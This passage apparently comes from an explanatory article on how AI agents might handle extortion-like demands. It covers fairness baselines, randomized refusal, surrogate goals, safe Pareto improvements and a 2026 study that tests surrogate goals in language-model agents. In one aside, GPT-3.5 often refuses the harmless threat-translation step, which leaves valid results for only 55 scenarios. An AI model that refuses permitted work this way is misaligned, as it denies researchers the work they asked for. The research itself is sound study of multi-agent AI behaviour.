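The demander's fair payoff depends on the baseline in both the letters and river cases. It is 0 for the letters, measured from silence, and 6 for the river, measured from diversion. If publication were the baseline for the letters, an equal split would give the demander 4.5, and the target would pay 4 every time. If the undisturbed river were the baseline, the demander's fair payoff would be 0. No refusal rate could keep its payoff that low, because the demander gets 2 even if the target always refuses.

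The forum post leaves the choice of standard open and mentions the ROSE value as one option. In the river case, that value gives the demander 2 plus a token amount, say 0.01. The target must then refuse a demand for 4 more than 99.5 per cent of the time. It loses almost 10 on average to avoid giving the demander about 2 too much, which makes sense only if enough demanders lower their demands in response.

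The target may also have to classify the demand before it applies the rule. One commenter argued that a threat is really a promise if the demander would be no worse off carrying it out than never making it. The post's writer agreed, except where someone has shaped the demander's preferences to extract a concession. To apply this exception, the target must find out where the demander's preferences came from.

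Under this rule, two parties who disagree somewhat about what is fair will usually still reach a deal. If a proposer thinks 6 out of 10 is fair and the responder thinks 5 is, they reach a deal about five times in six. Deals fail much more often when the parties disagree about the baseline. If the demander takes publication as the baseline and the target takes silence, the demander thinks 4 is a modest request, but the letters are published more than four times in five.

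A commenter asked whether a target should revise its idea of fairness after many failed deals. Revising it might let others exploit the target, but never revising it could waste nearly as much as never giving in. The post's writer answered that someone dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise it, and certainly not towards an asymmetric split.

Another problem is that a proposer may make a second offer. If a proposer first asks for 9 out of 10, gets it half the time, and otherwise settles for an even split, they average 7. The post's writer suggested rejecting every opening offer from such a proposer and explaining the rule before the next one. Agents that only predict each other can't explain anything, though each can work out how the other would respond to a refusal.

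Refusing at random also works only if the demander can predict how often the target refuses, but not whether it will refuse this time. If the demander can predict the random choice too, it can threaten only when the target will pay. In the letters case, a target that pays one time in five would then give the demander 0.8 on average, and the demander would never have to publish.

### Surrogate goals

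A surrogate goal is an extra aim that someone gives an agent so that threats will target that aim instead of anything the person cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Suppose the target in the letters case appoints an agent to deal with demands. The target makes the agent mind the demander burning 1 unit of the demander's own money as much as the agent minds publication.

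1. The demander can now threaten to burn the money instead of publishing. Either threat costs 1 to carry out, and the agent is equally likely to pay 4 in response.
2. If the agent pays, the payoffs are 4 and −4, as before.
3. If the agent refuses and the demander burns the money, the demander gets −1, as before, but the target gets 0 instead of −10.

The demander loses nothing by switching to the harmless threat, but it gains nothing either. To give it a reason to switch, the target could make the agent mind the burning slightly more than publication, though the agent would then pay more to prevent it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out the threat costs the target T and the demander C, and α measures how credible the threat is, the payment R maximises:

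(αT − R)(αC + R)

This gives a payment of R = α(T − C)/2. For a fully credible threat in the letters case, the payment is 4.5, or 5.5 if the agent minds the burning as much as a loss of 12. The calculation uses the carried-out threat, scaled by its credibility, as the disagreement point, which the paper acknowledges is debatable.

The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the agent's original goals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that if someone's surrogate goal is to prevent murder, a death threat targets both that goal and their own survival. Even when the goals are unrelated, a demander might put more pressure on the agent by threatening both.

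A surrogate goal doesn't require the target to decide whether the demand for 4 is extortion, because the target pays or refuses exactly as it would have before. But a surrogate goal helps only against some demanders. In the river case, the demander gains 2 by diverting the river and would gain nothing by burning money, so it has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money.

The agent must also know what the demander could otherwise have threatened. If it pays anyone who threatens to burn 1, people who have no letters will start making that threat. It therefore needs to compare the harmless threat with the one this particular demander would have made without the surrogate goal.

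### Tests in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on language models. They wanted an agent to respond to a threat to burn money just as it would to a threat to spend the same amount on harming its user. They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
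- A three-step procedure uses separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of this procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The main test set contains 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled each model's response 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which money might burn, 266 deliberately and 950 by accident. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026.

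Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt was far behind. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so it produced valid three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In scenarios without threats, it changed how often models acted to save the money by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed this by about 9 per cent. The single prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 per cent when it didn't.

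The researchers did not measure how often the agents mistook ordinary requests or offers for threats. Their scenarios without threats are about fires and people burning banknotes, not about buying and selling, so these percentages don't show whether an agent can tell extortion from trade.

When the paper explains surrogate goals, it describes a threat partly by what the threatener would otherwise want to do, but the prompts use looser definitions. The detection prompt describes a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something. The prompt that removes threats from the other test set defines a threat as any promise to do something harmful if a demand isn't met.

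Some of the resulting "threats" look like hard bargaining. In one, an airline will cancel a route unless the airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million a year. If the airport never responded to demands, the airline would keep flying, so the demand is extortion under the non-responsive test. The same demand is trade if the baseline is a world where the airline never existed and no other airline would have flown the route, because the airport wouldn't have had that income to lose. Another example of an effective threat, in the instructions given to the models, is an employee who will join a competitor unless he gets a raise.

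Threats to burn money are easier to recognise, because people seldom burn their own money for any other reason. The hard part is then translating the threat. In one example from the translation prompt, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher spends more on promotion, and the model has to turn this into a threat to leave. It can do so because it reads in the text that leaving was the author's alternative. Outside a test, the agent would have to work out the alternative for itself.

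### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to claim the desert. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

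The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to dislike two competing claims as much as they would have disliked a war. The representatives then face a choice with the same structure as before, so if they would have ended up at war, they now end up with two competing claims and no fighting. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

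The countries don't need to know what their representatives would have done, which matters because two sides may disagree about that (Sauerberg and Oesterheld 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*). In chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. The fair payoff of 2 in the forum post's example therefore depends on a compromise that both drivers might reject.

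Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the problem by improving every outcome at once. In their version of chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But the two can agree to write down "straight" or "swerve" and then carry out a replacement outcome:

| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
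|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first driver writes "straight", the second driver concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the drivers' incentives don't change. A driver who expected to win 5 can accept the agreement and still expect to win 5.

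A safe Pareto improvement is judged against how the agents would have bargained without it, including any threats and payments. A baseline for telling extortion from trade usually has to leave the demand out. In the letters case, if the target would have paid 4 without the improvement, it can still pay 4 with it, even though it would have kept the money if nobody had made a demand. The improvement makes the conflict less damaging but doesn't settle whether the demander should receive anything.

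Making conflict less harmful can also encourage demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain as before but switch to an outcome better for both if they fail to agree. Under certain assumptions, such agents need never do worse than if they had fully conceded. In the letters case, the demander gets 0 by conceding and the target gets −4 by conceding. They could reach the same payoffs after a refusal if the letters stayed private and the target threw away 4.

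Both would prefer this to publication, which gives them −1 and −10. But the demander would then lose nothing if its threat failed. With c = 0, the refusal rate p/(p + c) rises to 1, so the demander expects to gain from its threat if there is any chance that the target will pay. A surrogate goal avoids this because the demander still loses 1 when it burns the money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this incentive as an open problem in its 2026 research agenda. An agent may refuse to take part in an improvement if it expects the other side to demand more as a result. The agenda considers two conditions that might reassure the agent. The first is that the other side demands the same as it would if the agent did not take part. The second is that the other side demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the agent would not take part. Suppose the other side demands 60 per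 cent whether or not the agent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the agent would stay out. It then meets the first condition but fails the second.

Like many of the baselines, both conditions compare an agent's demand with what it would have demanded in a situation that did not arise. According to the agenda, existing results also assume that agents can verify what the others would have done in response to different commitments. It is unclear whether agents could do without such verification, for example by adopting surrogate goals that others can check directly. Agents that never communicate would have to rely on their models of each other.

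The agents must also choose among competing improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is playing the original game. Either side can return to that game by rejecting the proposed change, so both can accept the game as the fallback even if they disagree about how it would turn out.

An improvement on one way of bargaining may not be better than a completely different way, a further difficulty that the agenda credits to Oesterheld. For example, a target that sometimes pays for silence does better with a surrogate goal than without one, but it might do better still by always refusing, if enough demanders would then leave it alone.
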